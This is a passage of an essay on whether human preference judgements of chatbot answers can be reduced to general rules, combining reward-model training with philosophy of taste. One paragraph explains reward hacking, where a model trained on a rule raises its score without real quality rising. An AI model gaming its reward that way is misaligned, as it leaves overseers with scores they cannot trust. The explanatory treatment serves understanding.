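# Can Human Judgements of the Quality of AI Outputs Be Reduced to General Rules?

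## What a general rule of quality would be, and how human judgements train models

Developers train language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, partly on human judgements of quality. A person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use thousands of these picks to create a numerical score for answers, then train the model further to produce answers that score well. Nobody has to write down what makes an answer good. But if general rules lie behind the picks and someone can state them, developers could use the rules directly, as a reward in training or as a rough guide for checking outputs. Other people could also read the rules and object to them. Philosophers of art have long argued over whether judgements of quality follow such rules, and language model researchers now have large collections of recorded judgements on which to test the idea.

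For example, in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) asked paid annotators which of two chatbot answers was more helpful. The user had asked for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. One answer suggested, in a single sentence, a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other mentioned that people put mayonnaise and mustard in beef patties, claimed that the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is its use as a weapon, and offered more recipes. The annotator whose reading the paper reproduces chose the mayonnaise answer.

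Several rules could explain that choice, including "prefer the longer answer", "prefer the answer that offers further help" and "prefer the answer that surprises you". "Prefer the answer that names something a cook could use" seems to favour teriyaki, although mustard is a flavouring too. The annotator may also have followed no rule and been amused or tired. The researchers had blurred the text so that annotators had to uncover it with the mouse, and this annotator lingered on the phrase about the weapon. That is some evidence that the phrase mattered, but a reader may linger out of delight or bafflement. Annotators also chose a reason from a short menu, but its first entry, "More Helpful", doesn't explain why someone found one answer more helpful than another.

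### From judgements to a training signal

A preference pair is two outputs for the same prompt, with a record of which one a person judged better. De Langis and colleagues took 1,000 pairs from an older public dataset and had three people judge each. Commercial collections are larger and more careful. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA gathered over 40,000 samples. Three to five annotators judged each sample, grading the difference from "slightly better" to "much better" and justifying their choice in a sentence or two. The team then kept the three gradings that agreed best and discarded samples where even those three differed widely. Agreement in the remaining data is very high (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), which the team attributes partly to the filtering. The filtering makes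 sense for training, but it is a problem for anyone looking for general rules because it removes some of the cases most likely to break them.

To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. In the version that *Users as Annotators* (2025) sets out, each output has a hidden score r, and the probability that a person prefers output A to output B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

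P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose A has a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, and 1/1.45 is about 0.69, so the formula predicts that people will choose A about 69 times in 100. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Adding ten to both scores does not change the prediction, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

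The scores come from a reward model, which developers train on human judgements to give any output a number. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes, they usually start from an existing language model and replace the part that produces words with a single layer that produces one number. Training adjusts the weights, the internal numbers that determine what the model computes, to make the recorded choices more probable. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the choice the person made. In the example, if the person chose A, the penalty is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If the person chose B, it is −ln 0.31, or about 1.17, and training pushes on the two scores more than twice as strongly. This is logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, applied to the score gaps in tens of thousands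 of pairs.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several assumptions that the formula makes about people's judgements: there are no ties, every quality of an answer can be combined into one number, and preferences are transitive. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores can reproduce all three preferences. A good fit therefore does not show that people have a single mental scale of quality, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states explicitly that the formula does not imply that they do. The formula is an approximation, to be judged by how well it ranks the answers in pairs that were not used to fit it.

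A single recorded choice also hides disagreement. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a pair in which "Paris" beats "London" as the capital of France with one in which "fall" beats "summer" as the best season. Both are recorded as a single win. For 150 pairs, the researchers compared an ordinary reward model's predictions with estimates of how a wider public would split. The correlation was 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer and 0.57 for prompts with several. The estimates were three annotators' guesses about how ten people would vote, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but a lower correlation for prompts with several correct answers is what one would expect.

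Once the reward model exists, developers use it to train the language model. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace its techniques to control engineering, where designers can often specify a goal exactly, such as using the least energy. Researchers brought in human feedback for tasks whose goals were too hard to write down. This history is a reason to doubt that a general rule of quality is easy to write, but it does not prove that no such rule exists.

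An LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade or compare outputs, is a cheaper substitute for a reward model. The prompt may be just a question about which output is better. It may also include a constitution, a list of principles for judging across many prompts, or a rubric, a list of criteria that is often specific to one prompt.

### Principles, formulas and learned functions

People use "the rule" behind such judgements to mean different things. It can be a principle, a general statement in ordinary language of what makes an output better. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for extracting principles from preference pairs, gives the example "Select the more polite output". It can be a formula over features that someone can describe, which might add points for each hundred words and for headings and subtract points for refusing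 the request, with the weights fitted to data. It can also be the function that a reward model's weights compute, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number.

A function of that last sort can exist without a matching principle or formula, because training requires only that the preferred output in each pair get the higher score. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the objective contains the label but not which qualities decided it or how much each one counted. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People will guess that the student wanted small classes or the liberal arts, not a name that comes earlier in the alphabet. The standard reward model starts without that background knowledge, so any of possibly thousands of differences between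 the two options is an equally good candidate, and many different functions fit the same choices. The function that training produces may get most pairs right by using a mixture of features that no language has a word for.

Researchers can learn about such a function by testing inputs on it. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies, roughly 128,000 to 256,000 per model, as a one-word answer to the question of what is the greatest thing ever. Two models from the same developer gave their highest scores to different words, one to "LOVE" and the other to "freedom". More common words also tended to get higher scores. This was partly because cheerful words are common, but when the question was about the worst thing ever, the tendency held in eight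 of the ten models even after the researchers allowed for how positive or negative each word was. The tendency is a regularity in the models' weights, although presumably no annotator ever consciously applied a rule of preferring more common words.

The existence of a function that fits the judgements is a weak finding, because a table with a number for each output can perfectly reproduce any set of judgements without cycles. Such a table would not help predict judgements of new outputs. A reward model is interesting because it does better than chance on pairs that were not in its training data.

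### What makes a rule lawlike

Here, a rule counts as a law of quality only if it holds beyond the cases that suggested it, for other prompts and other judges. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) searched seven datasets for describable features of the responses that judges prefer. Among Reddit users, a definitive, unqualified answer raised the chance of being preferred by about 8 percentage points. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations that often turn to values and controversial topics, asserting a definitive opinion lowered it by about 8. These may be two different features, since a firm answer about a broken boiler differs from a firm opinion about abortion, and a narrower rule might fit both results. But each narrowing makes the rule apply to fewer cases, and a rule that needs narrowing for every new dataset becomes little more than a table of individual judgements.

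Someone must also be able to state the rule before seeing the case. Explanations after the fact are easy to produce, as the mayonnaise answer showed, and language models produce them as readily as people do. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* (2026), a report by a company that recruits research participants, describes a direct test. The company's researchers showed a language model which of two chatbots people had chosen, had it explain the choices, and reduced the explanations to features such as "commits to a recommendation". They then had the conversations scored for those features with the choices hidden. Although the explanations had sounded confident, adding these scores made predictions of people's choices slightly worse, by 1.4 percentage points. The test covers one set of features and one way of extracting them, so it does not rule out better ones, but it shows why a principle fitted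 to known choices needs to be tested on unknown ones.

Finally, a person or a program must be able to apply the rule without already knowing which output is better. "Has 200 words" is a neutral description because anyone can check it without judging quality. "Elegant" and "well organised" are evaluative terms because applying them requires a judgement of quality. "Polite" falls somewhere between the two. "Prefer the better-organised answer" may nearly always be true, but it leaves most of the judgement to whoever decides what good organisation is in a particular answer. Neutral descriptions can also require some interpretation. For example, two people may have to read an answer to decide whether it commits to a recommendation, but they can agree that it does while disagreeing about whether it should.

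The difficulty arises in practice when a language model has to apply the principles. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) found that the principles a model extracts from preference pairs are often so narrow that they rarely apply, while the broad ones tend to be vague and leave the decision to the executor. An executor is whatever turns a list of principles into a choice, such as a majority vote among them or an LLM judge that reads the whole list. If an LLM judge does well with the instruction "prefer the clearer answer", some of its success comes from its own sense of clarity, which it learned in training and nobody has written down.

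A reward model meets all of these demands to some degree. It applies to any text, its weights are fixed before the next pair of outputs arrives, and it works without any hint about which output is better. But it doesn't state its rule in a form that a person could read, so the dispute about general rules is mostly about principles and formulas.

### Coverage and accuracy

Clifford and colleagues measure a principle by its coverage, the share of preference pairs to which it applies, and its accuracy, the share of those pairs in which it favours the output people preferred. Suppose that in 300 of 1,000 pairs only one answer commits to a recommendation, and that people preferred that answer in 195 of the 300. The principle "prefer the answer that commits to a recommendation" then has a coverage of 30% and an accuracy of 65%.

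Neither number is much use without the other. Someone who used this principle alone and tossed a coin for the remaining 700 pairs could expect to get 195 + 350 = 545 right, or 54.5%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin for every pair. "Never describe mayonnaise as a weapon" might always be right when it applies, but apply to only one pair in ten thousand. "Prefer the better answer" applies to every pair and is always right, but it gives no guidance because using it requires already knowing which answer is better. The two numbers are therefore useful only for ranking principles that can be applied without a prior verdict. The numbers also don't determine what to do when two principles conflict, so the executor has to decide.

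### Prediction, statement and optimisation

The evidence bears on three questions whose answers are easy to confuse. The first is whether anything can predict how people will judge new outputs. The second is whether anyone can state the rule those predictions follow. The third is whether the stated rule still identifies good outputs after a model has been trained to satisfy it.

Researchers can use large studies of users' choices to test how well a predictor works. They set aside some pairs of outputs, fit the predictor to the rest, and count how often it picks the preferred output in the pairs set aside. Random guessing would be right about half the time, and no predictor can be perfect where people disagree. If people split 70 to 30 over a pair, even the best possible predictor will be wrong about 30% of them. Researchers can also test a predictor against the choices of experts, whose standards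 are more practised. This can reveal whether the predictor favours what is popular over what is good.

Formulas and extracted principles help show whether a rule of quality can be stated, provided that someone compares them with a predictor that does not have to be readable. Movva and colleagues made that comparison on subjective conversations, after removing questions with a correct answer. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1, their describable features scored 0.672 on average and a reward model scored 0.766. The features therefore achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The comparison cannot settle whether the remaining third is impossible to describe or has not been described yet.

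Only experiments that train a model on a rule can show whether the rule still predicts quality after optimisation. Recorded pairs of answers come from models that were not trained on the rule. In those pairs, an answer that commits to a recommendation may be better because a clear request or a well-understood subject made it possible both to commit and to answer well. A model rewarded for committing can learn to do so without either condition. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the quality it was meant to measure does not. A rule that is 65% accurate on recorded pairs could stay that accurate when a model is trained on it, or it could become no more accurate than chance.

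## The argument that there are no laws of taste

Early in the eighteenth century, some French critics wanted to judge poems with the rigour that Descartes had brought to physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* quotes one of them, Jean Terrasson, who wrote in 1715 that mathematics was the best preparation for literary criticism. On this view, a critic reasons from principles to the conclusion that a work is beautiful. Four years later Jean-Baptiste Dubos replied by comparing a work of art to a stew. People find out whether a stew is good by tasting it, not by working out the right proportions of the ingredients and measuring them. They can also tell whether the cook followed the rules of cookery without knowing those rules.

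Dubos did not deny that the cook had rules, only that the people eating use them. This leaves room for a regularity in their judgements that somebody else could discover. Understanding a poem takes more reasoning than tasting a stew, a difficulty David Hume addressed in 1751. Hume thought that readers may need a great deal of reasoning to understand a work, but that once they understand it, they judge its beauty by feeling rather than by further reasoning.

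In 1790, Immanuel Kant made an especially uncompromising case against rules of taste. He imagined someone reading him a poem that he does not like, then citing famous critics to prove that it is beautiful. The passages he dislikes may be the ones that satisfy the critics' rules. "I will stop my ears", Kant wrote, and he would sooner believe that the rules are false, or do not apply to this poem, than let them decide. His objection applies however good the rules are. Avci (2022) explains in *On the Defensibility of Aesthetic Judgments in Critical Theories* that, for Kant, a judgement of beauty must rest on pleasure that the judge feels when encountering the work, even though it also lays claim to everyone's agreement. Even if Kant accepted a proof that the poem obeys the rules, the proof could not give him that pleasure.

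The argument that there are no laws of taste is about what entitles someone to a verdict. Peters (2005), in *Evaluative Standards in Art Criticism*, makes clear that it doesn't tell us whether a rule could predict the verdict. Suppose critics studied many works that everyone finds beautiful and derived a well-supported law about which features give pleasure. If someone then felt nothing on meeting a work with those features, the critics would have to revise the law, because they could not tell that person to revise the feeling. The law therefore would not refute Kant, but it might still be right about most people. That would be nearly all a developer needs to predict which of two answers users will prefer.

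Peters also doubts that reasons cannot affect pleasure, because people sometimes come to enjoy a thing after learning that it serves one of their interests. Kantians reply that aesthetic pleasure is different because it has nothing to do with interests, and Peters objects that they have yet to explain the difference.

### What a critic's reasons are for

In *Critical Communication* (1949), the American philosopher Arnold Isenberg asked what critics are doing when they give reasons. Avci reports that Isenberg thought criticism, if it were a kind of argument, would need a verdict (this poem is good), a reason (it has a certain quality) and a norm (any work with that quality is to that extent good). The verdict does not follow from the reason without the norm, and Isenberg thought that critics have no norms to offer. He claimed that all the world's criticism contains no purely descriptive statement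 that would lead people to say in advance that they will like the work better if the statement is true.

That claim has two qualifications. The statement must be purely descriptive, which rules out "The colours are garish" because calling colours garish is already a complaint. People must also be willing to commit themselves before they see the work, because nearly any feature can look like a merit once someone has decided that the work is good.

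Isenberg's example is the critic Ludwig Goldscheider's description of El Greco's painting *The Burial of Count Orgaz*. Goldscheider traced an outline that runs steeply up and down around a monk on the left, curves around two saints in the middle, and rises and falls steeply again around a priest on the right. A reader may go back to the painting, see the wave, and think better of the picture. But nobody believes that paintings in general are better when their figures form a wavy line. Isenberg concluded that Goldscheider was telling people where to look, and that a critic's reason succeeds when the reader sees what the critic saw.

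Mary Mothersill took up this account in *Beauty Restored* (1984). She denied that there are laws of taste, but she also held that some judgements of taste are true. The two claims are compatible if a judgement can be true of one work without following from a law about all works. People can see that a book is red, for example, without inferring it from a principle. In passages that Peters quotes, Mothersill describes the critic's words as having an "ostensive" function, meaning that the critic uses them to point at particular qualities of a painting that have no names of their own. Peters finds it paradoxical that a quality could belong to only one work. The difficulty is plainer with written text, because another writer can copy any phrase exactly. But the writer can't reproduce the phrase's place among all the others without copying the whole text.

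If Isenberg is right, the short justifications annotators write for their choices are a poor basis for general rules. An annotator who praises the example in the third paragraph may be drawing attention to that example and have no view on whether answers should contain examples.

But Isenberg's claim is too strong as it stands. The British philosopher Sibley (1959), in *Aesthetic Concepts*, called it "highly questionable" and objected that Isenberg had not separated the qualities of works from people's likings. Someone who loves sea stories may be able to say in advance that they will like a novel more if it takes place on a ship. That statement about the setting is purely descriptive, and it predicts what the reader will like, though not whether the novel is good. Records of users' choices reflect many likings of this sort.

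### Why a description never guarantees delicacy

Sibley's own argument is more careful and concerns the words critics use more than their final verdicts. Anyone with normal eyes and intelligence can tell that a painting contains pale blues or kneeling figures. Telling that it is balanced, serene or lifeless takes what Sibley called taste, meaning an ability to notice things. He agreed that a balanced painting is balanced because of features anyone can see, and that it is fair to ask which ones. But he held that no list of such features guarantees that a painting is balanced.

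He reached this conclusion by comparing different sorts of concept. A shape is square if and only if it has four equal sides and four right angles. "Intelligent" has no such definition, but skill at chess can count towards intelligence and never against it, and a person with enough skills of that kind is undeniably intelligent. "Contract" is looser in another way, because an offer and an acceptance make a contract unless something such as fraud or duress defeats it. If we know that nothing of the kind happened, we know that there is a contract.

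"Delicate" does not work in any of these ways. Someone can tell us that a vase is pale pink, slightly curving and lightly mottled, and however many details they add, we may still wonder whether it is delicate. It doesn't help to hear that the vase has no sharp angles or loud colours. Slimness, lightness and pale colour typically go with delicacy, but they go just as well with being insipid or washed out, so an object with every feature characteristic of delicacy may be merely insipid. Work can likewise have the features of good work without being good, and Sibley noted that beginners often fail in this way. A bad imitation of Degas may resemble a good Degas more closely than a good Fragonard does.

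Many features do not even tend to make a work better or worse. Regular metre can make one poem forceful and another monotonous. The pale colour that makes one picture delicate may spoil the next. Sibley thought that even with a richer vocabulary and a sample of every shade and curve to refer to, people could not write down the conditions for delicacy, because it depends on the whole combination of features and a slight change might destroy it.

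Sibley made two concessions, the first of which is that neutral descriptions can rule a quality out. A picture that consists of a few very pale bars on a fawn ground, for example, cannot be garish. Simpson (1975), in *Aesthetic Appraisal*, prefers to say that brightness or vividness is a necessary condition of garishness, and thinks Sibley could have accepted this without harming his theory. If chatbot answers are similar, it should be easier to write rules that catch bad answers than rules that identify good ones. For example, an answer in a language that the user can't read is not clear, whatever else is true of it.

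The other concession is that a rule sometimes works within a narrow range of objects. Thinner glassware, for example, is more delicate, other things being equal. Sibley treated such cases as marginal. They may be less marginal for language models, which produce millions of answers to very similar requests, but each such rule would cover only its own narrow range.

### The dilemma

In a footnote, Sibley distinguished the question of how neutral features relate to qualities such as balance from the question of how those qualities relate to the verdict that a work is good. Other writers had conflated the two. His paper is about the first. Someone who accepts everything in it could still propose that balanced paintings are better than unbalanced ones, and leave it to people with taste to say which paintings are balanced.

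Peters combines the two questions in a dilemma for the American philosopher Monroe Beardsley, who had proposed that unity, complexity and intensity make works of art better. If "complexity" has a neutral sense, so that anyone can check for it, then the late works of Beethoven and Schubert are counterexamples, since both composers simplified their material and listeners admire some passages for their plainness. A defender of the rule may answer that the plainness adds to the work's complexity at some higher level. But it is hard to define this higher complexity except as the kind worth having. Although that definition protects the rule from the counterexamples, the rule then no longer explains why plainness improves one work and complexity another.

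According to this argument, nobody can get from a stated rule to the right verdict on an output without using taste. A rule of quality is a claim that outputs are better for having a certain feature. If people can check for the feature without judging quality, some outputs will have it and be worse for it, so the rule will be wrong about them. If they can't, whoever applies the rule must already use the judgement that it was supposed to replace.

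A developer might write the rule "prefer the more concise answer", which could be put in neutral terms as "prefer the answer with fewer words". Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish toddler. One answer gives a single figure. The other explains that the dose depends on the child's weight, states the daily limit and lists the signs that call for a doctor. The second answer is better, though it is longer. The developer might amend the rule to count only words that add no information, but that rule would not penalise an answer for describing how the drug was discovered. If the developer amends it again to count only words that add nothing the parent needs, someone has to decide what the parent needs, which is most of what it takes to judge the answer.

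The evaluative version avoids these amendments. On this version, a concise answer is one that wastes no words, and nobody is in favour of wasting words. But a defender of the rule can say that the annotator who passed over a one-sentence suggestion of teriyaki for a longer answer about mayonnaise did so because the teriyaki answer was skimpy rather than concise. If the annotator had chosen teriyaki, the defender could have praised it for being concise, so the rule fits both choices equally well and did not predict either of them.

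This is a good argument against treating "be concise" as a law, but both halves of it have gaps. The claim that every neutral feature has counterexamples is a generalisation from cases. Peters calls it plausible that other candidates will meet the same trouble as Beardsley's three, which is reasonable but unproven. A rule with a counterexample can also still be useful for prediction. For example, shorter answers might win 60% of the time. Whether a list of exceptions can rescue such a rule is a separate question.

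The trouble with the evaluative half of the dilemma is that judging whether an answer wastes words differs from judging whether it is the better answer. Two people can agree that an answer is padded but disagree about whether its warmth makes up for that. If they find it easier to agree about the padding, they can learn something from a rule that connects padding with lower quality. The dilemma applies fully only when the evaluative word means "good in this respect, in this answer", as "concise" sometimes does. Other uses of "concise" are closer to a description, so a rule that relies on them runs more risk of being wrong.

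Peters, who set out to defend standards in criticism, suggests instead that the features that matter may be relations between a work and other works. On this view, complexity is a merit when a composer develops an existing technique, and simplicity is a merit when it brings a tradition of complexity to a close. This fits Beethoven well. But to apply this standard, a historian would have to decide whether a plain passage concludes a tradition or merely abandons it, which seems hard to do without listening for which passages succeed.

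### The case for general criteria

Hume's rules of art avoid much of this argument because he claimed less for them. According to *Not Circular* (Windsor, 2023), the rules in Hume's essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) are observations about what has pleased people in all countries and ages. Hume gave few examples, but elsewhere he wrote that painters must balance their figures on the proper centre of gravity, since an unbalanced figure makes us think of falling and pain.

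Hume also discussed the Italian poet Ariosto, who broke the rules by mixing serious and comic styles and telling incoherent stories. He thought that Ariosto pleases in spite of these faults, through the force of his expression and the variety of his inventions. But he added that if readers did enjoy the supposed faults, the critics' rule would be mistaken: "If they are found to please, they cannot be faults". Because a rule of this kind only summarizes what readers enjoy, it has to give way when it conflicts with Kant's displeasure.

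However, Hume gave some readers' judgements more weight than others'. His standard of taste is the joint verdict of "true judges", who have delicate taste, practice, experience of comparing works, freedom from prejudice and good sense. He illustrated delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. One detects iron and the other leather, and people laugh at both until somebody empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap.

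Nothing like the key in Hume's wine barrel can confirm a judgement about a poem, so critics have accused Hume of arguing in a circle: good art is what true judges approve, and true judges are the people who approve good art. Windsor answers that time provides independent evidence, since Homer pleased ancient Athens and still pleases modern readers. Rules drawn from such works can then show whose taste is delicate. On this reading, Hume used rules mainly to test the judges. Such a test would appeal to anyone choosing annotators, but chatbot answers have no equivalent of Homer, because most are read by only one person, for a minute or so.

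Rules like Hume's also do not remove the need to read a work before judging it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* points out that two sonnets can share a form while only one is good, although knowing other sonnets does help a reader judge a new one more accurately.

Beardsley accepted that a specific feature can be a merit in one work and a defect in another. In Avci's account, he counted exact perspective as a merit in a Rembrandt etching and its absence as a merit in a Cézanne still life. But he thought that all specific merits and defects come under the three general ones. On this view, a play whose action covers thirty years is worse for it because the long span damages its unity.

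Avci describes these canons as general tendencies. Jovanović (2015), in *Consistency, Conversational Implicatures and the Generality of Critical Reasons*, finds a stricter claim in Beardsley's 1962 paper, namely that more unity, complexity or intensity always improves a work so long as the other two do not decrease. A single plain and beautiful passage of Schubert could refute the strict claim, but it would be little evidence against a tendency.

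Beardsley also answered Kant, writing that a critic's reasons should get people to acknowledge that a poem is good, whether or not they like it. Avci thinks that this leaves out the feeling that makes a judgement aesthetic. That may be a fair objection for poems, but it is weaker for an answer about tax law, which people can recognise as good without taking any pleasure in it.

Sibley rejected Beardsley's canons in a later paper, *General Criteria and Reasons in Aesthetics*. He argued that the parts of a work of art affect each other, so nobody can find the work's value by adding up its merits. For example, intense drama and humour are both merits, but each can ruin the other.

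But Sibley kept a weaker kind of generality, in which some qualities, such as elegance and grace, are positive in themselves. *The Riddle of Aesthetic Principles* (Strahovnik, 2004) describes a test for these qualities. A critic who calls a picture good because it is elegant doesn't need to explain further, but one who calls it good because it has a blue patch does. A critic who calls a picture bad because it is elegant has to explain how the elegance interferes with something else. The test shows which remarks need defending, but not how often elegance makes a picture better.

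Later philosophers tried to work out what "positive in itself" could mean. George Dickie took Sibley to mean that a work whose only relevant quality was elegance would be good to that extent. Jovanović replies that hardly any works have only one such quality, and Strahovnik adds that some qualities, such as originality, seem to be worth nothing without other merits.

John Bender answered on empirical grounds that elegance counts as a merit because it has regularly turned up in works that people admire, and that reasons appealing to it are general but open to defeat. Jovanović objects that such a regularity cannot explain why elegance improves a particular work, but it can support predictions without explaining that. Of the generalist positions, Bender's is the closest to what a large record of preferences could support, although a correlation does not show that adding elegance to a work would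 improve it.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

Oliver Conolly and Bashshar Haydar (2003) sort these positions using three claims, which Strahovnik sets out. The claims are that people give reasons for their judgements of art, that reasons are general and so depend on principles, and that there are no principles of aesthetic evaluation. Each is plausible alone, but anyone who accepts two of them has to reject the third.

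Isenberg gave up the claim that critics offer reasons, at least if a reason is something that supports a conclusion, a position Conolly and Haydar call illusionism. Particularists accept that critics offer reasons but deny that reasons have to be general. Generalists believe there are principles but disagree about whether these have exceptions. Conolly and Haydar read Sibley as a generalist who allows exceptions, but they defend a small number of principles that have none. They argue that elegance, grace and depth always count in a work's favour, while curves and blue patches matter only because they help people see such qualities. They compare these qualities to honesty, which they say always counts in favour of an action, even though telling the truth is sometimes wrong.

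Strahovnik's reply draws on the moral philosopher Jonathan Dancy's holism about reasons. According to holism, a feature that counts for something in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all, depending on what else is present. Reasons also need not combine by simple addition. Strahovnik applies this view to art and supports it with the example of a critic who praised *Nine*, a novel by the Polish writer Andrzej Stasiuk, for combining sentimentality and brutality. Most people would list both as faults.

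Conolly and Haydar argue that without principles our judgements would be inconsistent. Strahovnik answers that consistency requires only that people avoid contradictory beliefs and give the same verdict on cases that are exactly alike. Anyone who demands that a feature count the same way in different cases is assuming the generalism that Conolly and Haydar set out to prove.

Strahovnik also doubts that elegance can give principles much support. To call a work elegant is already to judge it favourably in that respect, so naturally elegance always seems to be a merit. Honesty is similar. Besides, we have no principle for inferring elegance from lines and colours. Conolly and Haydar have only moved the difficulty from reaching a verdict to deciding whether a work is elegant. This objection seems right, and it repeats the evaluative half of the dilemma.

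Strahovnik also objects that a theory with two kinds of reasons is unattractive. This objection is weaker, because some reasons might be more constant than others, as Strahovnik, following Dancy, allows.

Two of the particularist's objections are in tension. If the favourable judgement is part of the meaning of "elegant", the rule that elegance is a merit cannot be false but has very little content. If elegance can sometimes harm a work, just as sentimentality apparently helped Stasiuk's, the rule can be false, but it has content and someone could check how often it holds. An opponent of laws may raise either objection, but not both against the same rule in the same sense of the word.

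### What the argument leaves open

The argument gives strong reasons not to infer from a stated rule and a neutral description that an output is good. Developers who want a written rule to replace judgement in every case have good reason to take it seriously. It does not show that judgements of quality are unpredictable, and several of its proponents admitted this.

Sibley himself imagined a man with no taste who wants to hide the fact. By careful observation the man works out some generalisations, and with their help he "might frequently say the right things". Sibley's first objection was that the man lacks understanding. He has only guessed that a vase is delicate, not seen it, and would have no more reason to surround himself with delicate things than a deaf man has to avoid noisy places. Sibley also thought that the man could never be confident, since a slight change in an object might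 upset his calculations without warning. But the only way to find out how often he would be wrong is to count his mistakes. A reward model also has tens of thousands of recorded judgements to generalise from, while Sibley's man had only what he could pick up by listening to other people.

Simpson wrote in 1975 that suitably equipped machines could in theory recognise that a thing is red or that a piece of music is a fugue, because there are tests for these properties that do not depend on anyone's opinion. The only test for "garish" or "delicate", he thought, is human agreement. But developers fit reward models to human agreement, so the models use that test.

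Holism is also compatible with a function that fits the judgements. Strahovnik requires people to give the same verdict on works that are exactly alike. If they do, a function exists from full descriptions of works and their settings to verdicts, though it might be no simpler than a list of every case. Holism does count against a formula that gives each feature a fixed number of points, because a feature can help in one setting and harm in another. A reward model can represent such a feature, since the effect of one phrase on its score may depend on all the other phrases. Whether past cases are regular enough for a model to learn from is an empirical question, which philosophers can't settle by analysing words such as "delicate".

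It is also unclear how far an argument about art applies to a chatbot's ordinary work. Peters reports Stuart Hampshire's argument that artists do not start from a problem and then look for the solution. A chatbot usually does, because somebody has asked it for something. A neutral rule can check the answer if the user wants a fact, but everything Sibley wrote about vases applies if the user wants a poem. Most requests fall between the two, and for those the argument applies to the parts of the answer that the facts don't settle.

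Some philosophers still oppose fixed standards of taste. In *Legislating Taste*, Walden (2023) argues that to call something beautiful is to propose to other people what should count as an aesthetic experience. He compares this to a club deciding how to punish a member for breeding marmots in the cloakroom. The members want a punishment that suits the spirit of the club, but each decision helps to determine what that spirit is. Walden accepts that heuristics may guide aesthetic judgements, and many developers want only a heuristic. But if the rest of his argument is right, the standard changes as people discuss what is beautiful, and a rule that fitted last year's verdicts may not fit next year's.

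## Whether a rule with exceptions can still predict anything

Someone who believes that shorter answers are better can keep that rule even if a longer answer about paracetamol served a parent better. They can reply that they meant the rule to hold other things being equal, and that here they were not equal because the short answer ignored the child's weight. Scientists outside physics often reason this way. Economists hold that the price of a good rises when demand rises and supply stays the same, even though the price may not rise if a government has fixed it. Philosophers call such generalisations ceteris paribus laws, from the Latin for "other things being equal", and disagree about whether they have any content. If the laws of economics have content despite their exceptions, rules about the quality of answers might too.

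The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) distinguishes two meanings of "other things being equal". Taken literally, the phrase compares cases that differ in one respect. If a driver's blood alcohol rises and nothing else relevant changes, an accident becomes more likely. Researchers can test such a claim without knowing what else is relevant, by assigning cases to groups at random so that other factors differ only by chance. A developer could pad a random half of a set of answers and see whether judges like the padded ones less. But this would not settle which of two ordinary answers to prefer, since they may differ in many ways. For that, people usually rely on a looser meaning, that the rule holds provided nothing interferes, and most of the philosophical problems concern this meaning.

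### Lange's dilemma

A metal bar gets longer when someone heats it. The law of thermal expansion gives the amount:

ΔL = k · L₀ · ΔT

Here L₀ is the bar's original length, ΔT is the change in temperature and k is a constant for the metal. Lange (1993) points out in *Natural Laws and the Problem of Provisos* that the equation can fail if someone is hammering the bar inward at one end. Adding "unless someone is hammering on the end" would not cover a bar encased in rigid material, and it would needlessly exclude gentle taps on a frictionless surface, which only make the bar slide. The list of exceptions has no obvious end, and replacing it with "in the absence of other relevant factors" reduces the law to the claim that the relation holds when it holds, unless somebody can specify those factors.

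Lange's dilemma is that a law with exceptions is false without an exception clause and empty with an open-ended one. Lange attributed the dilemma to the philosopher Carl Hempel. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, argue that Hempel was instead discussing what physicists must assume when they apply an exact theory to a particular system.

The paracetamol case shows that "shorter answers are better" is false as a strict law. The case is consistent with "shorter answers are better unless something interferes", but so is any other choice an annotator could make, including the choice of the mayonnaise answer, because we can always say that something interfered. This problem comes from the exception clause, so unlike the dilemma about neutral and evaluative words, it arises even if everyone agrees how to count words.

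### Completing the rule

One remedy is to find the missing condition, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor called a completer. Roughly, a completer and the condition already in the law together guarantee the outcome, although neither guarantees it alone. Fodor did not expect psychologists to be able to state the completers of psychological laws in psychological terms. He thought they might need the vocabulary of neurology or even physics.

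Sometimes the condition that would complete a rule is easy to state. Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) point out in *Ceteris Paribus Lost* that the list of things that can happen to a metal bar is endless only if we avoid the terms of physics. A physicist can exclude both hammering and rigid casings by requiring that there be no external stresses on the bar's boundary. When such a condition is available, the three think it is just lazy to say "other things being equal" instead.

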